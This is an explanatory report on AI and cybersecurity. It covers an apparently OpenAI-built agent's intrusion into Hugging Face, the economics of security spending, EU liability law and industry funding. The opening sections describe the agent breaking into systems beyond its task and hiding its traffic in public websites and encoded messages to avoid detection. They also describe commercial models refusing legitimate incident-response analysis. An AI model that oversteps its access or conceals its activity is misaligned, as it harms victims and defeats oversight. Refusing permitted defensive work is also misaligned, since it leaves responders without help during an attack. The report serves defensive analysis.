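The agent was hard to spot partly because much of its traffic went through well-known public websites, which also made its activity hard to reconstruct afterwards. A simple search of the records found only a quarter of the secrets the agent had taken. The responders found the rest after working out how it had encoded its messages.

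Hugging Face then closed the routes through its dataset system, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It reduced what each account can do, separated its systems more strictly and cut its data-processing programs off from a cloud service that issues login details. Serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

A commentary in CyberScoop concluded that detection had worked, but too late to prevent the loss. Detection was fast by the standards of human intrusions. Google's Mandiant found that intruders it investigated in 2024 had typically gone unnoticed for 11 days, and Hugging Face removed this one in under five days. But this intruder took one action every 11 seconds, so even a few hours of warning on the Friday night would have helped a lot.

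### Commercial models refused to help

The responders began analysing the agent's records with leading commercial AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. They had to submit large amounts of real attack code, and the models' safeguards blocked many of the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's report that the models "refused a large part of that work".

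The safeguards are hard to get right because a responder who asks what a piece of malicious code does may send exactly the same text as a criminal who wants to reuse it. A model that sees only the text must either refuse both or help both. To tell them apart, it needs other information, such as proof that the customer belongs to a security team.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on its own computers. Analysing the records took hours instead of the usual days. The model decoded the agent's messages, rebuilt the sequence of events and separated real damage from false trails. Running it in-house kept the stolen passwords in those records away from any outside company.

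The refusals probably did little harm in this case, because Hugging Face had powerful computers and staff who knew how to run such a model. A town council attacked on a Sunday would have neither available. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether small firms had any way to do the same. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four small AI workstations, which together cost about $16,000 at launch. Setting them up during a break-in would still be difficult.

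Hugging Face therefore advises organisations to choose and test a model that they can run themselves before they need one. SANS, a security training organisation, also recommends having a tested model as the fallback, rather than relying on asking an AI company to lift the restrictions. An attack continues while the organisation waits for the company's answer.

AI companies could also approve responders in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the incident, and Anthropic's programme for vetted security teams also covers incident response. These programmes should help organisations that apply before they have a problem, but those organisations rarely have the weakest defences.

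GLM-5.2 was good enough to decode the attack, and anyone could download it, so closed models' refusals to do the same work stopped very few criminals. The episode doesn't show that safeguards are useless, and Hugging Face said it was not arguing against them. Refusing to write a new exploit is easier to defend, because the best closed models are much better at that than the open ones. AI companies could reasonably relax their safeguards first for tasks that freely available models already do well.

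### Weak protection or an exceptional attacker?

The July case supports both explanations. Untrusted uploads processed next to secrets, an account with far too many privileges and slow weekend alerting are familiar weaknesses. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* finds nothing new in the agent's techniques. Kaspersky sells security products, but Hugging Face's own team held a similar view, writing that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

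On the other hand, few attackers in July 2026 had anything like these models. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, given them a lot of computing power and set a task that rewarded persistence. OpenAI says the models got into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws, which even a well-run company can have.

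Most of the 17,600 actions failed. If one attempt in 2,000 gave an intruder useful access, a person who made 50 attempts a day for four and a half days would have about an 11% chance of at least one success. An agent that made 17,600 attempts would have a chance of more than 99.9%. The weakness is the same in both cases, but the company can no longer count on the intruder giving up.

Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, concludes that without extra safeguards, the best models will find an exploit if one exists. That may be too strong, since one successful attack can't show how often such attacks fail. How far an intruder can get after breaking in also matters. Accounts with narrower permissions could have confined the agent to a small part of the company, though they would not have kept it out of the dataset system.

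The small amount of damage is weak evidence of good protection, because the agent had no reason to do more. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever the agent tried a destructive command on the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. An attacker who wanted to harm users would have behaved differently after gaining permission to change source code. Other, untested checks might have stopped a harmful change before it reached anyone.

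Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, warns that techniques developed in leading labs eventually reach criminals. In July the best open-weight models could break all the way through an easy simulated network about one time in ten, so a criminal using one would probably have struggled to repeat the whole attack. That will change as open models improve. Hugging Face has fixed the particular weaknesses, but other platforms that open strangers' files automatically may well have similar ones.

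### The risk of relying on a few platforms

When millions of people depend on the same three or four sites, one break-in can hurt all of those people at once. Suppose 100 small platforms each serve 1% of users, and each has a 1% chance a year of a serious break-in. On average, 1% of users are affected each year. A single platform that serves everyone, with the same 1% chance, has the same average, but its break-ins affect every user at once, about one year in 100.

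The bad year would be more than 100 times as bad as a break-in at one small platform, because every company would need the same outside experts in the same week and none could switch to an unaffected site. Hospitals that could normally send patients to a neighbouring hospital might find that its booking program had failed too.

Concentration also has advantages. A large platform can afford a security team, and it can remove a harmful package for everyone at once. When npm requires better logins, all its publishers have to comply. If these advantages cut a single platform's chance of a break-in from 1% to 0.2%, the average user's risk is a fifth of what it would be with 100 small sites that each have a 1% chance. Splitting up the platforms would probably do more harm than good.

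Companies can reduce the danger without leaving the platforms by keeping their own copies of the packages and models they use and waiting a few days before accepting new versions. Even a one-day delay would have avoided the harmful versions of chalk and debug, which were online for two hours. But someone has to install new versions early for problems to be discovered, and a delay also holds back urgent security fixes. A sensible rule would exempt fixes for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

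### Who should pay for a free platform?

A platform that spends only enough to protect itself will leave its users exposed. Suppose an extra $10 million a year would cut Hugging Face's annual chance of a disastrous break-in from 2% to 1%. If a break-in would cost the company $100 million, the extra spending would save it an average of only $1 million a year. If a break-in would also cost users $2 billion, the average saving for the company and its users combined would be $21 million a year, more than twice the extra spending.

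Split among 13 million users, $10 million is 77 cents each. But even a small charge would put off students and hobbyists, and some would turn to unofficial copies that nobody checks. It makes more sense to charge the heaviest commercial users. Sonatype, which runs the main registry for the Java language, found in 2024 that 1% of internet addresses accounted for 83% of the data it sent out, and that many belonged to very large companies. A fee that applied only above a high usage threshold would keep downloads free for most people.

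Who should pay for protection also depends on who owns the platform. Microsoft owns npm and can easily afford to protect it. Hugging Face sells paid accounts and computing power, and its investors in a $235 million funding round in 2023 included Google, Amazon, Nvidia and IBM. These companies benefit from a safe supply of models, so Hugging Face can fairly ask them for money before it asks taxpayers. It has also signed the August open letter, which calls for money from both governments and AI companies.

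PyPI has the strongest case for outside money because a small nonprofit, the Python Software Foundation, runs it. In October 2025 the foundation turned down a $1.5 million US government grant because it would not accept the conditions on diversity programmes. The grant would have paid for tools to check every new package automatically. In January 2026 Anthropic pledged the same amount over two years, largely for security. The donation is welcome, but it would be unwise to rely on one company's donations to protect a registry that much of the software industry uses.

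Those who cause damage could also be held responsible for it. Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. He compared the break-in to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988 and led to a conviction. One reader replied that prosecutors had proved intent in the Morris case, while OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness, which the law was not written to cover.

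Civil liability could be a better fit, since a court can order a careless company to pay for damage it never intended. If AI developers had to cover the full cost when their agents broke into other systems, they would have a stronger reason to contain those agents, and a platform in Hugging Face's position could recover its clean-up costs. Liability would not help with the fake OpenAI tool or the npm worm, because a platform cannot sue makers who remain unidentified.

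## How much should an organisation spend, and why do many spend too little?

An organisation should keep adding to its security budget until the next dollar would save it less than a dollar of expected loss. Many spend less than would be best for society, because patients, customers and other companies bear much of the damage from a break-in. If the threat triples, an organisation should not necessarily triple its spending.

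### The last worthwhile dollar

The usual model for deciding how much to spend comes from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). L is the loss from a successful attack, and v is the chance that an attack succeeds against the protection already in place. Spending an extra amount z lowers that chance from v to S(z,v). The organisation's expected loss falls by (v − S)L, so its net gain is (v − S)L − z. The best z maximises this gain.

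L also allows for the chance that nobody attacks. If a break-in would cost $20 million and the chance of an attack is 50%, L is $10 million.

How much an organisation should spend depends on how quickly spending reduces S, the chance of a successful attack. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces S, but by less than the one before. One formula with this property is S = v/(az + 1), where v is the chance with no spending, z is the amount spent in dollars, and a measures how much protection a dollar buys. If a is 0.00001, the first $100,000 halves the chance of a successful attack, but cutting it to a quarter takes $300,000 in total.

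With this formula, one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by avL/(az + 1)² dollars. The organisation should stop when that reduction falls to $1, which happens when az + 1 = √(avL). Suppose a hospital group would lose $10 million in a successful attack, v is 20% and a is 0.00001. Then avL is 20 and its square root is about 4.47, so the best extra spending is 3.47 ÷ 0.00001, or about $347,000. This cuts the group's expected loss from $2 million to about $447,000.

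### When the threat grows

AI could change several of these numbers for the hospital group, with different effects on its budget.

| Situation | v | a | Best extra spending | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 0.00001 | $347,000 | 4.5% |
| Attacks succeed more often | 60% | 0.00001 | $675,000 | 7.7% |
| Attacks succeed more often, and each dollar protects less | 60% | 0.0000025 | $1.15 million | 15.5% |
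| Attacks succeed more often, but each dollar protects more | 60% | 0.00002 | $498,000 | 5.5% |

When v triples, the best amount to spend slightly less than doubles, because the same purchases remove more risk. If AI also weakens existing protections, so that a dollar buys a quarter as much protection, the best amount rises to $1.15 million, which is still less than a fifth of the $6 million expected loss.

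If a continues to fall, the best level of spending peaks at $1.5 million and then declines, because each dollar buys so little protection. The first dollar saves avL dollars, so once avL is below 1 the organisation should spend nothing extra. A small clinic with $150,000 to lose and a v of 60% would be in this position even with the original a of 0.00001, since its first dollar would save only 90 cents.

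Better defensive tools have the opposite effect. If AI doubled the protection each dollar buys, the hospital group could spend $177,000 less than in the second row and still be safer. Most warnings about AI concern the number of attacks or their chance of success, but a budget also depends on a, which is harder to estimate. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to find even the probabilities.

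The value of *a* also affects which systems to protect. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to using the model, gives the example of an invented manufacturer with 20 databases. Among those worth $100 million, one with a 20% chance of a breach gets $4 million, while one with an 80% chance gets only $3 million. The example assumes that spending reduces risk much faster for the weakest databases, so a few million dollars leave them safer than databases that were better protected at the start. That assumption seems too generous. Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, argues that the model needs a further condition on how the remaining risk varies with the original risk. A natural version of that condition would rule out the example's assumption, because equal spending should not leave a weaker system safer than a stronger one.

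### Is 37% the most that anyone should spend?

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for two families of formulas, the best extra spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. One family is S = v/(az + 1)ᵇ, with b at least 1. For this family, the ceiling is 25% when b is 1, as in the hospital example, and about 30% when b is 2, and it approaches 37% as b grows.

In the other family, S = v^(az + 1), very vulnerable systems are expensive to protect. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a secret that can leak through so many people that watching all of them would cost too much. If a is 0.00001 and L is $400,000, extra spending pays only when v is between roughly 10% and 70%. Below that range the system is already safe enough, and above it the money makes too little difference. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) reports the same pattern.

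Mathematicians later extended the 37% rule to any formula in which each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Some real purchases don't meet this condition. Suppose a water utility has 20 identical old controllers, each responsible for $50,000 of a $1 million expected loss, and replacing one costs $45,000. Every replacement is worth making, so the utility should spend $900,000, or 90% of its expected loss. The rule doesn't apply here because each replacement removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the one before, rising from a twentieth for the first to all of it for the last.

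Published counterexamples use the same idea. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed formulas that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and call for spending up to 50% of the expected loss. By relaxing one technical condition, he raised that share arbitrarily close to 100%. He credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, though Hausken's departed further from the original assumptions.

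The rule also concerns only spending beyond the protection an organisation already has, so it is a mistake to compare it with a whole security budget. It is a reasonable caution against buying more and more of the same thing, but a poor reason to refuse to replace the last few controllers.

### Costs and risks outside the model

The basic model leaves out start-up costs, which matter a great deal to small organisations. For example, a town's waterworks with an expected loss of $200,000 and an a of 0.00001 does best to spend about $41,000 extra, which leaves it about $17,000 better off. If it must first pay $60,000 for a part-time specialist, it would do better to spend nothing. If ten such towns shared the specialist, each would pay $6,000 and still be better off. A waterworks that seems careless may therefore be making a sound decision given its options, and a shared service could change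 that decision even if the threat stayed the same.

Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of public assets. They assume that an organisation considers a certain loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million equally bad. Most people would pay extra to avoid the second, especially if it included deaths, so the best level of spending is higher. The 37% rule is therefore unsuitable as a limit on the budget of a hospital or a power grid.

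Timing matters too, because attacks often come in bursts, for instance after someone discloses a new flaw. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. In one simulation, each attack triggers 0.6 more on average, so 27 attacks that weren't triggered by earlier ones eventually lead to 67.5 in total. The model also assumes that protection becomes less effective as technology changes. In numerical tests, an organisation that adjusted its spending as attacks arrived did significantly better than one with a fixed plan. This supports keeping some money in reserve for bursts of attacks, though a hospital can't hire and train a security team during one.

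### An attacker who can give up

In the Gordon-Loeb model, nothing an organisation does affects how often it is attacked. But a real attacker can decide that a target is no longer worth the effort. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, added an attacker who makes this choice. In their results, a small change in a system's initial vulnerability can switch the best policy from "all in" to no spending. The best level of spending can also approach the whole potential loss, far higher than under Gordon and Loeb's formulas.

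Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, treat finding flaws and repairing damage separately. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other responds after seeing that choice. Here the defender first pays for a speed of finding flaws, m, and a speed of repair after a break-in, μ. The attacker sees both and decides how hard to search for a flaw. If the attacker finds one first, it profits until the defender finishes the repair.

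The attacker gives up once the product of the defender's two speeds, m × μ, reaches a threshold. The threshold rises with the attacker's profit and search speed, and falls as searching gets more expensive. In the paper's main example, both of the defender's speeds start at 1, the threshold is 4, and half the time the attacker breaks in. To deter it, the defender could raise one speed from 1 to 4, which takes three extra units, or raise both to 2, which takes two. If each unit costs $1 million and the expected loss without them is $4 million, spending $2 million to deter the attacker is worthwhile.

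Deterrence can also be too expensive. If a unit of finding costs $1.5 million and a unit of repair costs $2 million, the defender does best to buy a little of each and accept some break-ins. The probability of a break-in then falls from one half to one third, and the expected time the system stays compromised falls from 0.5 to about 0.2 time units.

When searching costs the attacker an eighth as much as in the main example, the defender should put all its extra money into repair, even though a unit of repair costs twice as much as a unit of finding. Its expected time compromised is then 0.30 and its spending and losses total 4.10, compared with 0.79 and 6.57 for a defender who can buy only faster finding. If AI makes attacks very cheap, backups and fast response may be a better purchase than another search for flaws.

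Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration and did not fit them to real attacks. Their model has one attacker, one defender and one flaw at a time, and the attacker pays for its whole search in advance. The model also assumes the attacker knows exactly how good the defences are, which is more plausible for a spy agency that studies one ministry than for a criminal who scans thousands of clinics. The paper is about AI systems, such as assistants that read documents, so applying it to a hospital network is an extrapolation.

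The paper also proves that repeated testing will eventually remove every flaw from a system that doesn't change, as long as each remaining flaw keeps some chance of being found, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. With 100 flaws and a 10% chance of finding each one per round, 73 rounds are enough to be 95% sure that all are gone. If only one repair in ten works, reaching the same confidence takes about 760 rounds. The backlog among open-source maintainers suggests that many projects are closer to the slower case.

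### Losses that fall on other people

The calculation so far includes only the organisation's own losses. Suppose the attack on the hospital group would also cost patients, suppliers and neighbouring hospitals $30 million. Economists call this an externality, a cost of one party's decision that falls on others. The loss to society, L, is then $40 million. With v at 60% and a at 0.00001, the best level of spending for society is about $1.45 million, more than twice the $675,000 that is best for the group.

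The extra $775,000 would prevent about $1.55 million of expected losses, but the hospital group would save only $387,000 of that. Outsiders, like the users in the Hugging Face example, would save the rest, so the group's managers can spend too little even if they fully understand the danger.

Gordon, Loeb and colleagues later added externalities to the model and found that optimal spending rises by at most 37% of the expected external loss, according to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024). In the hospital example, that ceiling is $6.6 million but the actual increase is $775,000, so the ceiling is too loose to help set a budget.

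The gap is probably larger for organisations that many others depend on. In the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model linked institutions that use agents built on the same AI model. In their analysis, each institution spends too little on prevention, by an amount proportional to how far its failure would spread. The two Federal Reserve economists, writing in a personal capacity, see this as a case for regulation. They also conclude that monitoring cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible, but this follows largely from their assumption that no review can stop the irreversible step. That assumption does not hold for a bank that can delay a suspicious payment by an hour.

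Externalities can also lead to too much spending. If a company buys a $100,000 system that merely sends the attacker to an equally valuable neighbour, the company gains, the neighbour loses and society is $100,000 worse off. Cheap AI attacks may make this less common, because more attackers will be able to afford to try both companies.

### Weakest links and free riders

In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian examined what happens when several parties share the same protection. The outcome depends largely on how their efforts combine.

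Sometimes the least careful party determines everyone's safety. If five clinics share a network and one still uses a factory password, an intruder can enter through that clinic and reach the rest. The other four gain little from spending more on their own login systems. They might do better to pay for a better login system at the fifth clinic, but each would rather another clinic paid.

In other cases, one party's effort can protect everybody. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same open-source program, and a $50,000 review of its code would save each of them $200. The review is worth $200,000 in total, but no single company would pay $50,000 to save $200. Companies also have an incentive to wait in case someone else pays. The users of curl who bought no support contract during its month without vulnerability reports behaved much as Varian's model predicts.

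These cases call for different kinds of help. Public money for the shared network should go to the clinic with the factory password, even if its managers have done least to deserve it. For the shared program, one grant to its maintainers would be much cheaper than helping 1,000 companies protect themselves separately.

### Buyers who cannot tell and sellers who do not pay

Hospitals often can't judge how secure the software they buy is. Suppose a safer booking program costs its maker an extra $10,000 per customer and saves each hospital $30,000 in expected losses. A hospital that could confirm this would pay $10,000 more. If it can't tell which program is safer, it will buy the cheaper one, and the careful maker will lose sales. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the market for used cars.

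Software makers also escape many of the costs when their products fail. Their licences usually exclude or limit liability for a customer's losses, and a customer such as a hospital has little power to renegotiate the terms of a program that thousands of others use. A failure may still hurt a maker's reputation, but customers who find it hard to switch can't punish it much.

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in 2001 that bad incentives cause many security failures. He compared how countries dealt with disputed withdrawals from cash machines. American banks had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying, while British customers usually had to prove that the bank was wrong. British banks became careless and suffered more fraud, although they spent more on security than American banks did. Other differences between the countries may have contributed, but the comparison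 suggests that making someone responsible for losses can improve how they spend money as well as how much they spend.

### Liability, insurance, standards and subsidy

Liability deals with externalities most directly. If the hospital group had to compensate everyone it harmed, its own L would rise to $40 million and it would choose to spend $1.45 million without a regulator telling it how to spend the money. But victims often can't prove which organisation's mistake let an intruder in. If courts made the group pay only one time in ten, it would count the outside losses as $3 million and spend about $783,000.

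Bankruptcy limits liability further. A company worth $5 million can't lose more than that, so by the same formula it would spend about $448,000 on security however much damage it might cause. Liability therefore works better on a large company like Microsoft than on a firm with three programmers. Many unpaid open-source maintainers would probably stop if they were liable.

Insurance helps if the insurer charges less for better security, because the customer then has the same reason to invest as if it bore the loss itself. That would bring the hospital group's spending to $675,000. The group would spend more only if the policy also covered claims from outsiders and those outsiders could win. If the premium does not depend on security, insurance gives the group a reason to spend less. Insurers can also demand basic protections. The Canadian city of Hamilton's insurer denied its claim because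 a login check was missing. Attacks that hit thousands of customers in the same week are harder to insure, because insurers normally rely on unaffected customers' premiums to pay claims.

Minimum standards suit cheap protections that almost every organisation should have, because the regulator can require them without estimating anyone's losses. Since April 2024, Britain has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices that connect to the internet. A similar rule for industrial controllers would have helped in Aliquippa. Standards work less well for complicated protections. Requiring a small clinic to adopt an expensive programme designed for a large hospital could waste its money, and inspectors may check paperwork instead of security because it is easier.

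A subsidy can close the gap without bankrupting the organisation. To get the hospital group to spend $1.45 million, the government would have to pay 75 cents of each dollar. Subsidising the whole budget would cost taxpayers about $1.09 million, some of it for things the group would have bought anyway. Subsidising only the spending above $675,000, which the group would have spent on its own, would cost about $581,000. But the government would need to know that baseline, and the group would have a reason to understate it. Paying for new shared services avoids much of this problem, because small utilities weren't buying them before.

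For small public operators, the best combination seems to be free shared help and a few basic security requirements, since fines would come out of the same budget as repairs. The case for legal duties is strongest for large software makers, because they can afford to pay for the harm they cause and their decisions affect far more people.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the broadest attempt so far to impose such duties. Its stated reasons are that products have widespread flaws and inconsistent updates, and that buyers lack the information to choose secure ones. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), it covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, including baby monitors, smartwatches and apps. Medical devices fall under separate rules.

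Makers must assess the risks of each product, design it to meet basic security requirements, and fix flaws throughout a support period. This period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product and last at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €250 million.

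Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report attacks on flaws in their products. According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a maker that learns of such an attack must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send more detail within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. ENISA's reporting website was open by 14 September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The reports could eventually supply some of the missing evidence about which flaws attackers use, but they are confidential, so buyers and insurers will benefit only if the authorities publish the results in some form.

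The act is less strict about open-source software. It exempts volunteers who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for, and it puts light duties, with no fines, on foundations and other organisations that support projects meant for commercial use. A company that builds an open-source component into its product must choose it carefully, tell the maintainer about any flaw it finds, and share any fix it has written. This deals with one kind of free riding, but maintainers will still have to review the fixes, and nobody has to pay them for it.

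Most of the act takes effect on 11 December 2027, probably well after defenders have lost their head start. Products sold before that date are subject only to the reporting duty, unless the maker later modifies them substantially. A pump controller sold to a utility in November 2027 could run until 2047 without the act ever requiring its maker to supply a patch.

The fines also go to governments rather than victims. Compensation comes under a separate EU directive on defective products, which member states were due to apply from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, and its maker can be liable for harm caused by a missing security update. It covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not a business's lost income. A patient injured because of a flaw in a hospital's software might have a claim, but the hospital would have to rely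 on its contract with the maker for its own losses.

The United States has no equivalent general law. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making software companies liable for failing to take reasonable care, but Congress did not pass such a law before Biden left office. American rules instead cover particular products. Since 2023, for example, makers of new internet-connected medical devices have had to give regulators a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale, but most scanners already in hospitals predate that requirement.

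## How much is being spent, and by whom?

Customers worldwide will spend about $247.5 billion on security products and services in 2026. AI companies have promised more than $1 billion of help to other organisations, but most of it is access to their own models. Small utilities and open-source maintainers receive very little cash.

### What the world total counts

The $247.5 billion is a forecast by the research firm Gartner, which expects $276.1 billion in 2027, according to Software Strategies Blog. It covers purchases such as firewalls, security software and outside consultants, but not the wages of an organisation's own security staff. Wages make up about 37% of security budgets in one large American survey. If that share held worldwide, the total including wages would be nearly $400 billion.

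Gartner puts spending growth in 2026 at 12.7%, excluding exchange-rate effects. The new AI models of 2026 seem to explain little of this growth. Just over six months before Anthropic announced Mythos, Gartner's *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, 2025) already put 2026 spending at $244 billion and growth at 11.6%. The spending forecast has risen by only 1.4% since then.

Software Strategies Blog found that revenue at 17 listed security companies grew by a median of 17.3% in the latest quarter. But listed companies can grow by taking customers from smaller rivals, so the whole market may not be growing that fast.

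Only about 1% of the total goes to securing AI itself. Gartner (2026) expects customers to spend $2.8 billion in 2026 and $4.8 billion in 2027 on products such as tools that control how staff use AI. A company could spend heavily on such tools and be no better prepared for an intruder who uses AI.

Estimates of security's share of technology budgets vary widely. Gartner's total for security spending is about 4% of the roughly $6 trillion the world spends on information technology. Security Boulevard's *Survey Sees Drop in Cybersecurity Spending Growth Rates* reports a share of 10.9% in a 2025 survey of 587 security chiefs, down from 11.9% a year earlier. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports 5.8% in a survey by RH-ISAC, a security group for retailers and hotels.

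The retailers' figures also look inconsistent. They spent an average of 0.75% of revenue on security and 3.9% on information technology, which would make security about 19% of IT spending. Perhaps different companies answered each question, or a few companies raised one of the averages. Either way, a company that uses 5.8% as a target could be copying an artifact of the survey.

### AI gets the new money, but there is little of it

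The best recent evidence on company budgets comes from the annual survey that the security advisory firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search published in September 2026. It covered at least 500 American security executives (Muncaster, 2026, *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*; Lagonsin, 2026, *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets*). AI was the top priority for new spending for 69% of them, but 55% had flat or shrinking budgets, and median budget growth was zero.

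*AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports that overall spending in the same survey rose by 5%, compared with 4% a year earlier. If the 5% is an average, it is consistent with most companies keeping their budgets flat. For example, if six companies in ten keep their budgets flat and the other four raise theirs by 12.5%, the average rises by 5% and the median doesn't change.

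The survey also suggests that companies are paying for new tools partly by spending less on other things. Software rose from 29% to 35% of security budgets in a year. At those shares, a company whose budget grew from $10 million to $10.5 million would spend $775,000 more on software and $275,000 less on everything else, including staff. Some of the software may save staff time, and 91% of the executives said AI was making or would make their teams more productive. But tools that find more flaws also create work for the people who fix them.

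Small companies spend a larger share of their revenue on security but still can't buy much. Jones gives typical budgets of about $1 million for companies with revenue of up to $100 million, and more than $30 million for those above $10 billion. At those rates, a company with $100 million in revenue spends about 1% of it on security, and one with $10 billion spends about 0.3%. If the smaller company spends 37% of its $1 million on staff, it can afford perhaps two or three specialists.

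The results of a global survey by the consultancy BCG are more encouraging. Over 80% of about 300 security leaders said they were continuing to increase their budgets into 2027. But that figure counts a 1% increase the same as a 50% increase, and it partly reflects planned spending. BCG ran the survey in March, before Mythos. The IANS survey probably misses some of the reaction to Mythos too, because many companies had set their 2026 budgets by April.

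Overall IT budgets are not growing much faster. Gartner's *CIO Planning for 2027* projects that they will grow by an average of 3.7% in 2027, before adjusting for inflation, while funding for AI agents will grow by 31.8%. Security teams will therefore have many more agents to monitor, on budgets that may hardly grow.

### Bank of America's contractors

Bank of America is an example of how much a well-funded organisation can spend on fast patching. It added 1,000 outside contractors to its 3,000 existing staff to work through flaws found by Mythos and similar models (Kobie, 2026, *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*). Brian Moynihan, the chief executive, told CNBC that the bank had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a quarter on fixing software and improving its controls against money laundering.

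Nobody outside the bank knows how much of this was spent on patching. CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026), a Chinese trade report, puts the combined cost at "more than $200 million" and notes that Moynihan did not break it down. At $1,000 a day each, 1,000 contractors would cost about $65 million over a 13-week quarter. That rate is a guess, but the estimate suggests that contractors might not account for most of the bill.

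In 2021 Moynihan said the bank was spending more than $1 billion a year on cybersecurity, or about $250 million a quarter. An extra $65 million would raise that by roughly 25%, which a bank can absorb. He expects the cost to fall because the bank brought in the contractors to clear an initial backlog and does not plan to keep them. That may depend on how many more flaws the next model finds.

### NATO's tenfold rise

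NATO's spending on cyber defence has risen tenfold, according to an official cited in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (DiMolfetta and Konkel, 2026). InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026) describes a rise from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year and attributes it partly to threats from Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. The article gives no exact amounts or starting year. A tenfold rise over two years would be a very large response to AI, but over ten years it would be growth of about 26% a year, much of it before AI could do useful hacking.

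The sums are also far too small to be the combined spending of NATO's members, since the US military alone asked for about $14.5 billion for cyber operations and defence in 2025. The sums presumably cover the alliance's own networks and shared programmes.

NATO members also have a target of spending 1.5% of national income on defence-related needs. In its *Defence Investment Update* (2026), NATO expects 17 of them to meet it in 2026. Spending on protecting networks counts towards the target, but so does spending on civil preparedness and the defence industry. A country could therefore meet the target without spending more on cybersecurity.

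### What the AI companies have given

The AI companies' largest contributions are in credits, which a recipient can spend only on the donor's models.

| Donor | Announced | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | August 2021 | $10 billion over five years | A broad security programme, including $100 million for outside foundations |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | $10 million | Credits for defenders |
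| Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2026 | $12.5 million | Grants for open-source security |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Up to $100 million | Credits for Project Glasswing |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | $4 million | Donations to open-source foundations |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | $1 billion | Largely subsidised access to its cyber models |

These amounts should not be added together. Google's $10 billion includes improvements to its own products that it would have needed to make anyway. Anthropic's $4 million consists of $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation and $2.5 million for the Linux Foundation's security projects. The $2.5 million may be Anthropic's share of the joint $12.5 million.

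OpenAI's $1 billion is the main sum pledged since the August letter, whose signatories asked AI companies for "significant funding". In November OpenAI also announced it would work with NATO under the same Daybreak programme, InternetUA reports.

Credits cost the donor less than their face value. If a company charges $100 for model use that costs it $40 in computing, a gift of $100 million in credits costs it $40 million. The company may also gain customers, because a security team that has built its routines around one model has a reason to keep paying when the credits run out. The credits are still useful to the recipient, who would otherwise pay the full price or go without.

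### Why credits do not pay for repairs

Suppose a maintainer receives $10,000 in credits and uses them to produce 200 reports of possible flaws. At three hours each, checking them takes 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work. At $100 an hour, that labour costs $60,000. The credits cannot pay for it, so they add to the project's list of problems without giving anyone time to work through them.

Credits can fund some of the repair work, since a model can draft a patch, write tests and spot duplicate reports. A maintainer who starts by using a model for these tasks may save time overall. But somebody still has to decide whether the patch is right, and a hospital can't use credits to pay a technician on a Sunday or replace an old scanner.

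Project Glasswing reached this limit early. By late May, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

Anthropic has since started working with Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that helps maintainers sort and handle reports. This help is closer to what maintainers need. If the foundations spent all of Anthropic's $4 million in donations on engineers, the money would pay for about 27 years of one engineer's work at $150,000 a year.

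### Governments

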